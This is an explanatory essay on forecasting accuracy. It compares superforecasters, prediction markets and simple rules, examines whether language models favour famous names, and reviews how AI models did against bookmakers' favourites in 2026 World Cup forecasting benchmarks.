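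Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to estimate where the advantage came from. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each added about 10%. Better statistics for combining the forecasts added about 35%. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases and to extrapolate trends, so it partly taught the simple rules themselves. Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the next year, as it would have if they had just been lucky.

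All these margins are over other people, so they show that careful forecasters can do far better than a casual crowd but not how far either group was ahead of a simple rule. The project's best forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Always answering No would also have been right whenever the answer was No, and Tetlock and colleagues do not report how often that was. The 86.2% also includes the last days before a question closed, when the answer was often fairly plain.

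The advantage also shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. Tetlock told the same Edge class that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. He said it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance five years ahead, and those who managed it still did no better than simple extrapolation. The 2024 paper found a partial exception. In forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes.

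Long-range questions also require care with base rates. If an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People often average the yearly figures, which gives 1%, or add them, which gives 100%.

### Markets and crude models

Markets ought to predict better than individuals, since they pay people to bring in information and give more weight to those willing to bet more. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) examined how much better they do, using American football, baseball and films.

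For football they had 7,152 National Football League games from 1978 to 2008, with Las Vegas odds and, for some games, prices from the betting exchange TradeSports. They compared these markets with two very crude models. One gives the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of the time. The other, the win-loss model, starts from that 58% and adds half the difference between the two teams' records over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 10 of its last 16 and the visitors 6 of theirs, the forecast is 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2, or 70.5%. The win-loss model does not account for injuries, players or weather.

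They also used two polls. One averaged entries in an online prediction contest with cash prizes. The other asked 100 people a week on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and paid them three cents a forecast, right or wrong.

Goel and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and result. For probabilities, the square of this error is the Brier score. They also converted every forecast into a predicted points margin and measured the error in points.

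| Forecast | Brier score, home team to win | Error in points, all games | Error in points, lopsided games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 | | |
| Home team 58% every time | 0.240 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Win-loss model | 0.221 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Average of contest entries | 0.221 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Las Vegas | 0.212 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| TradeSports | 0.212 | 13.3 | 13.0 |

The rows cover different seasons, and the Brier scores could be off by about 0.005 because the published errors have only two decimals. Still, the market's error in points was only 3% lower than the win-loss model's and 1% lower than the contest average's. The Mechanical Turk forecasters picked winners about as well as the win-loss model, but their probabilities were less well calibrated. The market's forecast also didn't seem to leave out any obvious information. When Goel and colleagues added the two teams' identities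 to it, the error stayed at 13.3 points.

If most football games are close to a coin toss, no method has much chance to stand out, so Goel and colleagues also looked only at games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 and one that had lost at least 9. These made up 37% of the games and are in the last column of the table. The home-team rule got worse because it treats a mismatch like any other game. The win-loss model did not get worse, and Las Vegas was still only 0.3 points ahead of it. Lopsided games are more predictable, but the win-loss model captures nearly all of the extra predictability because it measures the gap between two teams' records.

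The results for baseball were similar. Over 19,633 games, the market and the win-loss model both had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for always forecasting 50%.

Films are a different kind of test, since nobody designs film releases to keep the result in doubt. Goel and colleagues predicted the opening-weekend takings of 97 films, using a logarithmic scale because a blockbuster earns hundreds of times what a small film does. Their crude model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before. Its error was 0.69, and the error of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films, was 6% lower at 0.65. The model was typically out by a factor of 2.0 and the market by a factor of about 1.9. Assuming that every film earns the average $8.1 million was out by a factor of nearly 7.

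Goel and colleagues accept that a gain of a few per cent can be worth a lot to someone who bets or trades every day, but they doubt that it would change many decisions in business or policy. They attribute the small gain to steeply diminishing returns to information, with two or three facts providing most of the predictive power available. Forecasters of sales and economic series have had similar experiences. In *Forecasting*, a survey of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) describe simple methods as robust and less prone to overfitting, or mistaking accidents in past data for patterns.

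### Alexander's reply

Daniel Reeves, one of the study's four researchers, used it to argue that human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case AI will level off at or slightly above them. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the study in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

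His main point is that the same gain looks small or large depending on what it is compared with. Going from the home-team rule to the win-loss model cut the football error by 0.8 points, and going from there to the market cut it by another 0.4. The market's gain was large, half as much as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. The film model also used basic information like this, since the number of screens already separates a blockbuster from a film showing in three cinemas.

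He also argues that sport is designed to resist prediction. Salary caps and drafts even out the teams, because people would not watch a league with obvious results. The Wimbledon data support his argument. Tennis has no salary cap, and the Brier score of the betting odds was about a quarter lower than that of the official rankings. In the football data, the market's Brier score was only about 4% lower than the win-loss model's. A gain of 3% therefore reflects the nature of American football more than forecasting in general.

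He then compares football with world events. In football, always forecasting 50% scored about 0.04 Brier points worse than the market. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, it scores about 0.13 points worse than the site's professional forecasters. He concludes that these forecasters have removed about three times as much uncertainty as one would expect from the sports study.

### How much of the 0.13 would a base rate take?

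Both of those gaps are measured against a constant 50% forecast, which is a poor baseline for questions about world events because most of them ask whether something unusual will happen. A gap of 0.13 puts the professionals at a Brier score of about 0.12. How much of that gap is skill depends on the share of questions that resolved Yes, which Alexander doesn't give. The table shows the score of a constant base-rate forecast for several possible shares.

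| Share resolving Yes | Base-rate rule's Brier score | Part of the 0.13 it takes | Part left for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

If one question in five resolved Yes, the professionals' lead over forecasting the base rate every time would be 0.04, the same as the whole gap in football. But they would have removed 25% of the base rate's error, while the football market removed about 12% of the error of the 58% rule. So Alexander is probably right that world events leave more room for skill than American football does, but "three times" is likely too high.

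A constant is also the weakest rule available. Alexander's example of an easy geopolitical question is whether the US will bomb Canada in the next month. He is right that a forecaster can be 99% sure of the answer, but so can anyone who assumes that nothing will change. As with the lopsided games, the easy questions are easy for the crude rule too.

Simple rules may be harder to apply to tournament questions. Organisers tend to avoid questions with obvious answers, as IARPA did, and the base rate may be hard to find for those that remain. The abstract of *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* says geopolitics has "elusive reference classes", meaning that it is unclear which past cases count as similar. Two people could apply the base-rate rule to the same question about a ceasefire and get 10% and 40% because they chose different past cases. The only way to know how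 well a rule would do is to write it down in advance and score it on the same questions.

### Irreducible uncertainty

Even a perfect forecaster would not score zero. If an event has probability q given everything anyone could know beforehand, the lowest expected Brier score any forecaster can get is q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event at 90% and about 0.01 for one at 99%. Statisticians call this irreducible part of the error aleatoric uncertainty. The best expected score on a set of questions is the average of their q(1 − q) values.

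Nobody can observe q, because each event happens once or not at all. A score of 0.12 could come from a perfect forecaster facing questions that all had a true probability of about 86%, where no improvement is possible. It could also come from a mediocre forecaster facing questions that someone better informed could have answered with near certainty. Every forecast and outcome could be identical in the two cases.

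It is also unclear what "everything anyone could know" includes. More data would have removed most of the doubt about British growth in a quarter that had already ended. Gardner and Tetlock's example at the other extreme is the Arab uprisings of 2011, which began with the suicide of one Tunisian fruit seller. What followed depended on millions of people guessing what the others would do. American intelligence analysts knew that the region was unstable, but it had been unstable for decades.

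Comparisons with a perfect score can therefore mislead. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on the ForecastBench index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He correctly describes this as much better than guessing and much worse than omniscience, but if the best attainable score on those questions were 72, superforecasters would have almost no room to improve.

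Sceptics about prediction disagree about where the limit comes from. Some think the world itself is unpredictable, as Collins (2016) explains in *Why prediction is pointless*, while others blame the human mind. Machines might get round a limit of the second kind. Whenever someone forecasts better than the previous best on the same questions, the limit must be further away than people had assumed, as IARPA discovered in the first year of its forecasting tournament. Market prices are not the limit, since Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that polls of forecasters can do better. No result can show that the limit has been reached, because failing to improve may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet.

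Alexander guesses the limit of AI forecasting by analogy, on a scale where always saying 50% scores −20, professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect record scores about 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on crude models, its limit is 56. If the gain is like that of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary professionals, the limit is 65. A comparison with chess gives 85. He estimates that if a market gave 50% to an event that later happened, AIs with these scores would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that some of this is rough arithmetic done with the help of AI, and the answer depends almost entirely on which analogy is right.

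## Do language models forecast by recognising names?

The recognition heuristic is the simple rule that a language model could most easily follow without being told to. Without web search, everything a model can produce about a team, a candidate or a country comes from its training text, which mentions some names millions of times and others hardly at all. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models recalled facts about popular subjects more accurately than facts about obscure ones. Famous names also tend to be successful ones, because journalists write more about winners. The training text plays the same role as the newspapers in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's study of German cities. A model that picked whichever name occurs more often in its training text would therefore get many forecasts right.

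### Counting names in the training text

Most AI companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders cannot count the names in it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses OLMo, a family of models whose entire training text is public. That text contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers sampled 5,000 names of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products), counted how often each name occurs, and kept the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned names of each type. They compared the counts with Wikipedia page views and with OLMo's answers when they asked it which of two names is more popular.

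| Names compared | Correlation of page views with mention counts | Correlation of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo's answers with mention counts |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The 1,000 most mentioned | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| The 1,000 least mentioned | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The correlations in the top row make the model look better than it is, because the sample leaves out the middle of the range and very famous names are easy to tell from very obscure ones. World Cup teams and presidential candidates are all well known, so the second row is the better guide to them. Even there, the model's answers follow the mention counts more closely than page views do. OLMo has evidently learned roughly how often names occur, though this experiment cannot show whether that affects its answers to other questions.

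### Why the yes-or-no rule does not fit

The recognition heuristic depends on recognising some names but not others. In *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference*, Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog (2012) used a computer model of human memory and found that forgetting can make the heuristic more accurate.

Large models have less of this useful ignorance than people do, but they have some. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other names. A separate model counted an answer as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the question had not supplied. On average, more than 95% of the models recognised a winner of a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal, 40% recognised an ordinary working researcher, and 12% recognised a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.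 Almost every model must recognise France or the main candidates for the American presidency, so the yes-or-no rule cannot choose between names like these. It might still work for qualifiers at a small tennis tournament or candidates for a local council.

For well-known names, the version to test is a graded one, which Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) call the fluency heuristic in *Fluency Heuristic*. When a person recognises both names, it predicts that the one that comes to mind faster scores higher. The researchers timed 160 students in Basel as they pressed a key to show whether they had heard of various American cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires. When a student recognised both names in a pair and the response times differed by at least a tenth of a second, the faster name scored higher on population, revenue, record sales or wealth 58% to 66% of the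 time.

Choosing the name recognised faster is better than guessing but worse than choosing the only name recognised. In a second study with 120 students, when a student recognised only one of two cities, it was the larger one 82% of the time. When the student recognised both, the one recognised faster was larger 64% of the time. The corresponding figures were 69% and 58% for companies, and 56% and 55% for musicians. Speed was more informative when the gap between recognition times was large. The city recognised faster was the larger one in 71% of the pairs with larger gaps and 55% of the rest.

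Researchers cannot time a model's recognition with a key press, and asking the model how well it knows a name does not work either. When Li and Shi prompted models to choose which of two names they recognised better, each model's choices tracked how widely the other models knew the names (a correlation of about 0.6) but had almost no relation to what that model could recall. Researchers therefore have to measure fluency from outside the model, using page views or mention counts.

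### What popularity does to a model's answers

In the newest experiment, Abdallah and colleagues wrote several versions of each four-option quiz question, keeping the right answer but changing the wrong ones. They measured each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views. In one version, all the wrong options are more famous than the right one. On one of these questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the right answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of 874 questions each got right.

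| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All wrong options more famous | All wrong options less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |

The two large models scored 6 to 7 points lower when the wrong answers were famous. The small models' scores barely changed or improved, perhaps because a world-famous name that has little to do with the question is easy to rule out. Abdallah and colleagues put more weight on a negative correlation, about −0.86 on average over 22 small models, between being right and choosing a popular option. Much of that correlation is built into the test, because when every wrong option is more famous than the right one, any wrong answer, even a random guess, is a more famous option.

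They also report that about 29% of the small models' errors against famous options came on questions that the same model got right against obscure ones. That figure alone does not show a strong effect. Llama-3-8B scored about the same in both versions, so it must have got nearly as many questions right against famous options but wrong against obscure ones.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, tested investment picks, which are closer to forecasting. He gave Claude financial data on about 500 large American companies and told it to choose the 20 best-value shares using only those data. Claude saw the companies' stock-market codes in one condition and anonymous labels in the other. Over five runs, an average of 7 of the 20 picks differed between the two conditions, though some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. Cuccarese attributes the changes to brand recognition,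 but the companies that moved up most consistently when Claude could see the codes were Elevance Health and Cigna, two health insurers that are hardly the best-known brands in the index.

In the same paper, Cuccarese ran a similar test on possible targets for cancer drugs, and 16% of the top 20 changed. The gene KRAS moved from fifth to first when Claude could see its name, and Claude's stated reason was that drugs against it already exist. A name can therefore bring relevant knowledge as well as fame. He does not claim that either set of picks is better, and he had no later results to score the shares against.

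*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing the fluency heuristic in models. Ten open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, compared pairs of cities by population, rivers by length, stadiums by capacity and so on. Each model also gave the numbers themselves, and its choices often disagreed with its own figures. The models would have been more accurate if they had picked the item for which they gave the larger number.

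To separate popularity from the correct answer, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which the more popular item was larger half the time and smaller the other half. They balanced the order of the names and the accuracy of the model's own numbers in the same way. The models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular item was larger. A ratio of 1.2 could mean 60% right when the more popular item was larger and 50% when it was smaller. The order of the two names usually mattered more. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position it favoured.

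The largest models relied more on their own numbers, especially when those numbers were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering added 5 to 9 points of accuracy. Today's leading models are far larger and reason at length by default, so fame probably has less influence on how they answer such comparisons. This may not hold for forecasts, because a model cannot have memorised next week's result, and Lehmann and colleagues found that models used shortcuts more often when their own numbers were unreliable.

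None of these experiments scored a forecast against a later result, and no published study appears to have tested the recognition or fluency heuristic on models' forecasts. The football benchmarks cannot settle the question, because most World Cup favourites are famous teams. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026) the models' picks tracked the betting line, and in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* all four agents backed the favourite in each of the eight matches that they all got wrong. A model that picks famous teams and a model that picks strong teams could both produce these results. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) recommends comparing models with bookmakers' odds, Elo ratings (which rise and fall with a team's results), rankings, favourites, host nations and human crowds, but does not mention fame.

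### A baseline made only of fame

A fame-only baseline needs a count for each side and a way to turn the two counts into a probability. Page views are free and exist for almost any team or politician. Counts of mentions in the training data are closer to what a model learned from, but researchers can obtain them only for open models such as OLMo. Mozafari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between page views and mention counts for the most-mentioned organisations, so it would be sensible to try both.

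If one side has A page views and the other has B, a simple formula for the first side's chance is

p = Aᵏ ÷ (Aᵏ + Bᵏ)

where k is a number that the researcher estimates from earlier matches. If k is 0, fame is useless and every forecast is 50%. If k is 0.5 and one player has four times as many views as the other, the forecast is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%.

The views have to come from before the event, because a team's page gets more visitors when it wins. A window of many years probably suits a closed-book model better than last month's views. Li and Shi found that models still recognised people who had won a Nobel Prize decades ago, and that for news events the peak of public attention predicted recognition far better than its duration did. A team that was briefly world-famous may therefore stay prominent in a model long after its best players have retired.

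The researcher then scores the baseline and the model on the same matches. If the model does no better than the baseline, it has shown no skill beyond recognising famous names. This holds however the model made its forecasts. Finding out how it made them requires a different test.

### Pairs in which the famous side is weaker

Agreement with the fame baseline cannot show whether a model's picks follow fame or strength. Suppose the more famous player is also the stronger one in 80% of tennis matches. A model that always picks the stronger player and ignores fame will still agree with the fame baseline in 80% of matches. Hilbig and Pohl raised the same objection to the studies of people.

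The informative matches are the other 200, in which the famous player is weaker. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives an example of such a conflict pair from geography. People tend to think that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. In sport, a researcher could find conflict pairs by comparing page views with current ratings or odds. Players from countries with little English-language coverage are a likely source. In Li and Shi's data, an average of 64% of the models recognised a computer scientist at an American university, compared with 33% for one in China and 26% for one in India.

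The researcher would then ask the model for a closed-book pick on every match, with the names in both orders, and compare how often it chooses the famous side in the two kinds of match. These are made-up results for three models:

| Picks the famous side when it is stronger | Picks the famous side when it is weaker | What the picks follow |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | Almost entirely fame |
| 95% | 50% | Fame and strength about equally |
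| 95% | 10% | Mostly strength |

Hilbig and Pohl proposed a similar measure for people. Their discrimination index is how often a person chooses the recognised option when it is correct, minus how often they choose it when it is wrong. It should be zero for someone who uses recognition alone. In sport, the index works better if the stronger competitor counts as the correct option, rather than the winner, because the stronger competitor sometimes loses. The tennis model that always picks the stronger player would score 100 points based on strength but only about 27 based on results.

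Pachur (2011), in *The limited value of precise tests of the recognition heuristic*, warns that showing that a heuristic fits imperfectly teaches little unless another model fits better. A researcher can make that comparison by predicting a language model's picks from the gap in fame, the gap in strength, and both together, then checking which predicts best on matches left out of the fitting.

If a model picks the famous but weaker side in most conflict pairs, that does not prove it uses fame, because its information may be out of date. A closed-book model has no information from after its training ended, and a player who has declined since then may have been the stronger one at the time. The test therefore needs ratings from that date as well as current ones. Fame may also carry information that ratings miss, as it did at Wimbledon, where adding recognition to the official rankings slightly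 improved the forecasts.

To show that the name causes the pick, the researcher has to change the name and keep everything else the same, as Cuccarese did with the shares. Hiding names is difficult. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies in a set of transcripts after a simple program had masked the names, though only 9% after a language model had done the masking. A list of recent results would be enough to identify most football teams. Invented names are also a problem, because a model can guess a person's nationality from the name alone. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes checking for this by asking the model in which country the name is common and seeing whether that matches its original answer.

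Some of the data already exist. Schröder and colleagues have published all their World Cup forecasts, and their closed-book prompts contained the team names, stage, kick-off time and venue but no rankings or odds. For knockout matches the models also gave each team's chance of going through, which removes the problem of draws. But if 20 of the 104 matches were conflict pairs, the estimate of how often a model picks the famous side could be off by about 20 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take about 400 conflict pairs. Tennis would be a better source, since the professional tours have thousands of matches a year, many of them involving players whom some models may not recognise.

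## Did language models beat the favourite in sport?

At least six groups of researchers asked language models to predict the 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup, played between 11 June and 19 July. The models answered before kick-off, so they could not have memorised the results, and bookmakers offered odds on every match. That makes the tournament a good test of whether models forecast sport better than the favourite-wins rule. On the whole they did about as well as the rule, mainly because they nearly always picked the favourite.

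### Turning odds into a forecast

Ding, Guo and Xu report one of the tests in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, and published their data as *wc2026 agents*. Before one of Canada's group matches, a winning $1 bet returned $1.83 on Canada, $3.65 on a draw and $4.70 on the other team. These odds imply probabilities of 54.5%, 27.4% and 21.3%. Scaling them down to sum to 100% removes the bookmaker's margin and gives 52.8%, 26.5% and 20.6%.

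This is the most common way to remove the margin, but Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) point out in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* that it assumes bettors lose the same share of their money on every outcome. Bettors tend to lose a smaller share on favourites than on outsiders, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias, so the method makes favourites look slightly less likely to win than they are. One alternative is to raise every percentage to the same power, chosen so that the total is 100%. For Canada's match that power is about 1.03, which gives 53.5%, 26.3% and 20.2%. Goto and colleagues compared several methods on 90,014 football matches at five bookmakers. Their own method, which lowers every percentage by the same number of standard errors, was the most accurate for most bookmakers among the methods that need no past results.

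The choice of method changes Canada's chance by less than one percentage point. That would not matter in most comparisons, but it could at the World Cup, where the scores of the best models and the odds sometimes differed only in the third decimal place.

Picking the bookmaker's favourite is the natural simple rule in sport because anyone can look up the favourite in seconds without knowing anything about the teams. Bookmakers' odds are also hard to beat, as they were at Wimbledon and in the earlier football tournaments.

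Where there are no odds, a rating can identify the favourite, and the choice of rating may not matter much. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (Csurilla and Csató, 2026) compared Elo ratings with the total value of each squad on Transfermarkt, a website whose users estimate players' transfer values. It used only figures from before each season to forecast 600 matches in the Champions League and Europa League. The two measures were almost equally accurate, and combining them improved the forecasts only modestly.

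### How often the favourite won

Researchers report different counts of how many matches the favourites won. Ding and colleagues found that the bookmaker's most likely outcome occurred in 71 of the 104 matches, or 68.3%. *WorldCup Arena* identified the favourite from the handicap line, the head start in goals that a bookmaker gives the weaker side, and found that the favourite won 67 matches, or 64.4%. This four-match difference is larger than the gap between most models and either version of the rule.

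Part of the difference probably comes from extra time. *WorldCup Arena* used the score after 90 minutes for every match, and counted seven of the 32 knockout matches as draws, including the final, which Spain won 1–0 in extra time. Ding and colleagues also say they used the 90-minute result, but only four drawn knockout matches appear among the errors that all their models shared. They may have counted some extra-time wins as ordinary wins.

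Of the 104 matches, 27 were level after 90 minutes, so a forecaster who never predicted a draw could have got at most 77 right, or 74%. Language models are also limited by predicting too few draws. The six models in *WorldCup Arena* each predicted between 8 and 14.

The 72 group matches give a cleaner comparison because they had no extra time. They are also the only matches for which a tally of the higher-ranked team's results is available. The tally comes from a weak source, a personal blog post called *Using AI to predict the outcome of World Cup games* (2026), which repeats results from a website that compared five models with the FIFA rankings and one human.

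| Forecaster | Correct results in 72 group matches |
|---|---|
| Bookmaker's most likely outcome (Ding and colleagues) | 48 |
| Side favoured by the handicap line (*WorldCup Arena*) | 46 |
| Higher FIFA ranking | 45 |
| Four models with web search (Ding and colleagues) | 45 to 48 |
| Six models with web search (*WorldCup Arena*) | 46 on average, 49 at best |
| Five models on the website in the blog post | 40 to 47 |
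| Ten assistants, all forecasting before the tournament (*AI World Cup 2026*) | 42 to 46 |

No group of models clearly beat the three simple rules at the top, and some did worse. *AI World Cup 2026* has the lowest top score, probably because its assistants had to predict every group match before the first one started. But the FIFA rankings probably also dated from before the tournament, and only one of the ten assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat them, by a single match. Six of the ten got 42 matches right.

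*AI World Cup 2026* reports accuracies of 58% to 64% but does not compare them with any bookmaker, rating, favourite or human, which it lists as a limitation. The 64% result is two correct matches short of what picking the bookmaker's favourite would have achieved, though it looks respectable on its own for a sport with three possible results.

### Seven models' probabilities

Probabilities are more informative than picks, and Schröder and colleagues collected the most detailed set. They asked seven models for forecasts before each stage of the tournament, and again 24 hours and two hours before each match. They repeated this with and without web search and with two versions of the prompt, collecting 8,736 forecasts in total.

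Average Brier scores for forecasts made 24 hours before kick-off ranged from 0.506 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.546 for Mistral Large. None of the 21 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant. The probabilities from any two models had an average correlation of 0.943. Because the forecasts were so similar, averaging all seven models improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over that of a typical model.

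The comparison most favourable to the models used open-book forecasts from two hours before kick-off. Gemini's Brier score was 0.497, against 0.498 for the average of bookmakers' closing odds. Gemini was the best of seven models, and choosing the best one afterwards biases the comparison in its favour. Over 104 matches, the 0.001 gap adds up to about 0.1 Brier points, which changing the forecasts for two matches by a few percentage points could produce.

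Schröder and colleagues did not score a simple rule that assigns the favourite a probability, but one is easy to work out. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Rezaei and Samadi, 2026) tested several simple models on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, using teams' current Elo ratings and, in some cases, their recent form. These models picked the right result in 51% to 55% of matches. Someone who knew this in June 2026 might have given every favourite a 55% chance and the other two outcomes 22.5% each. That forecast scores 0.304 when the favourite wins and 0.954 when it does not. With 67 favourites winning within 90 minutes, the average is 0.535.

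| Forecast for the 104 matches | Brier score | Share of the uniform forecast's error removed |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each outcome | 0.667 | 0% |
| Favourite 55% in every match | 0.535 | 20% |
| Seven models, closed-book, 24 hours before | 0.535 | 20% |
| Favourite 64% in every match (uses hindsight) | 0.522 | 22% |
| Seven models, open-book, 24 hours before | 0.512 | 23% |
| Bookmakers' closing odds | 0.498 | 25% |
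| Gemini 3.1 Pro, open-book, 2 hours before | 0.497 | 25% |

On average, the closed-book models did exactly as well as a rule that gives every favourite the same chance of winning. This is quite a good result for models with no access to odds or news, since they had to know from their training which team was stronger. But a person with a list of favourites would have done equally well by applying the rule, without analysing individual matches.

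### Does web search help, or does it just find the odds?

Web search improved the average score by 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.040. This was the clearest effect Schröder and colleagues found, and it was larger than most of the differences between models. They then used a keyword list and another language model to classify the reasons that models gave for 1,456 forecasts, and had people check 196 of the labels. Odds or markets came up 60 percentage points more often with search than without it, recent form 68 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often.

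So an open-book model that matches the market may simply have read the odds. Schröder and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not show what actually influenced its forecast. The models may also have made good use of team news, but the timing of the forecasts is some evidence against this. Forecasting two hours before kick-off instead of 24 improved the open-book score by only 0.002, although the later forecasts could use 22 more hours of news about injuries and expected line-ups.

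Separating the two explanations would require letting models search without showing them the odds. *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, by Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, came close to this for the last 56 matches of the tournament. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro two roles, one working from statistics and the other from news, and told it in both not to use betting odds. A third role criticised the two forecasts and a fourth combined them. Each forecast consisted of three exact scores with probabilities, and each score earned points for how close it was to the result, weighted by its probability.

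The news role averaged 1.07 points a match, the bookmakers' odds 1.03, the combined forecast 1.03 and the statistics role 1.01. This is weak evidence that a model can match the market without relying on its prices, because the ban on using them was only an instruction in the prompt. A search could still return a match preview that quoted the odds, and the statistics role was allowed to use Elo ratings and squad values, which are enough to identify the favourite in most matches.

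In two of the other tests, the researchers gave the models betting information. *WorldCup Arena* put the handicap line, which shows the bookmaker's favourite, in the prompt for every match. The six models picked the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches and averaged 63.9% correct, against 64.4% for the rule of always picking the favourite. Only Claude Opus 4.8 beat the rule, by two matches. A majority vote of the six models got 65.4% correct, one match more than the rule.

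The models were more accurate than picking the favourite in the round of 32 (86.5% against 81.2%) and much less accurate in the round of 16 (52.1% against 75%). Neither gap means much, because the rounds have only 16 and 8 matches, so one match changes accuracy by about 6 points in the first and 12.5 points in the second.

### Thirteen systems against three baselines

The other test that supplied odds was the similarly named *WORLDCUPARENA* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026). It covered 13 systems, counting some models twice, with and without search. Nine received a prepared package of squads, recent form, statistics, news and any available odds. The other four, including a deep-research agent that runs long web investigations, had to search for their own information.

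Accuracy ranged from 58.6% for Gemini Deep Research to 70.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with search. Wang and colleagues compared the systems with three baselines, and the conclusion depends on which baseline is used.

| Baseline | Correct results | Systems out of 13 that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's most likely outcome | 65.4% | 8 |
| BetVictor's most likely outcome | 68.3% | 2 |
| Most common pick in a group of football fans | 69.7% | 1 |

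Most of the systems beat the prediction market, but nearly all of them lost to a group of fans. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the systems and baselines did not all cover the same matches and the baselines date from different times before kick-off. The best system beat BetVictor by 2.4 percentage points, which is two or three matches.

Searching for information did not help in this test. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini that searched with versions that were given a prepared package. On the matches that both versions had covered, all three models had a higher overall score with the package, though that score also covers line-ups, goals and match statistics. This is compatible with Schröder and colleagues' finding that search improves forecasts, because their closed-book models had no odds or recent news, while the prepared package contained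 both.

All 13 systems also got some of the same matches wrong. Before Spain played Cape Verde, Polymarket-style prices and bookmakers both strongly favoured Spain, with a market probability of 89.1%. Every system predicted a Spanish win by 3–0 or 4–0, but the match ended 0–0. All 13 also backed France in the third-place match, which England won 6–4. The systems were right 75.5% of the time on average when the market gave one outcome a probability of at least 65%, and 55.4% of the time when no outcome had more than 50%. Much of their accuracy therefore came from matches with an obvious favourite.

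### Four agents and the market

Ding and colleagues compared models with the market most directly, because they scored both the probabilities and the bets of four models with web search. The market's Brier score was 0.4688, better than those of Claude Opus 4.8 (0.4705), Grok (0.4706), ChatGPT (0.4729) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.4828). On the log score, Grok and Claude beat the market by 0.004 and 0.001. The market was at a small disadvantage because the knockout odds were opening prices and the models could read later ones.

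These scores are about 0.03 better than those from Schröder and colleagues, and so is the market's. How each study treats extra time could explain most of the gap. If three draws were counted as wins for a typical favourite, the average Brier score would fall by about 0.02. Brier scores from different World Cup studies are therefore not comparable, even though the studies cover the same 104 matches.

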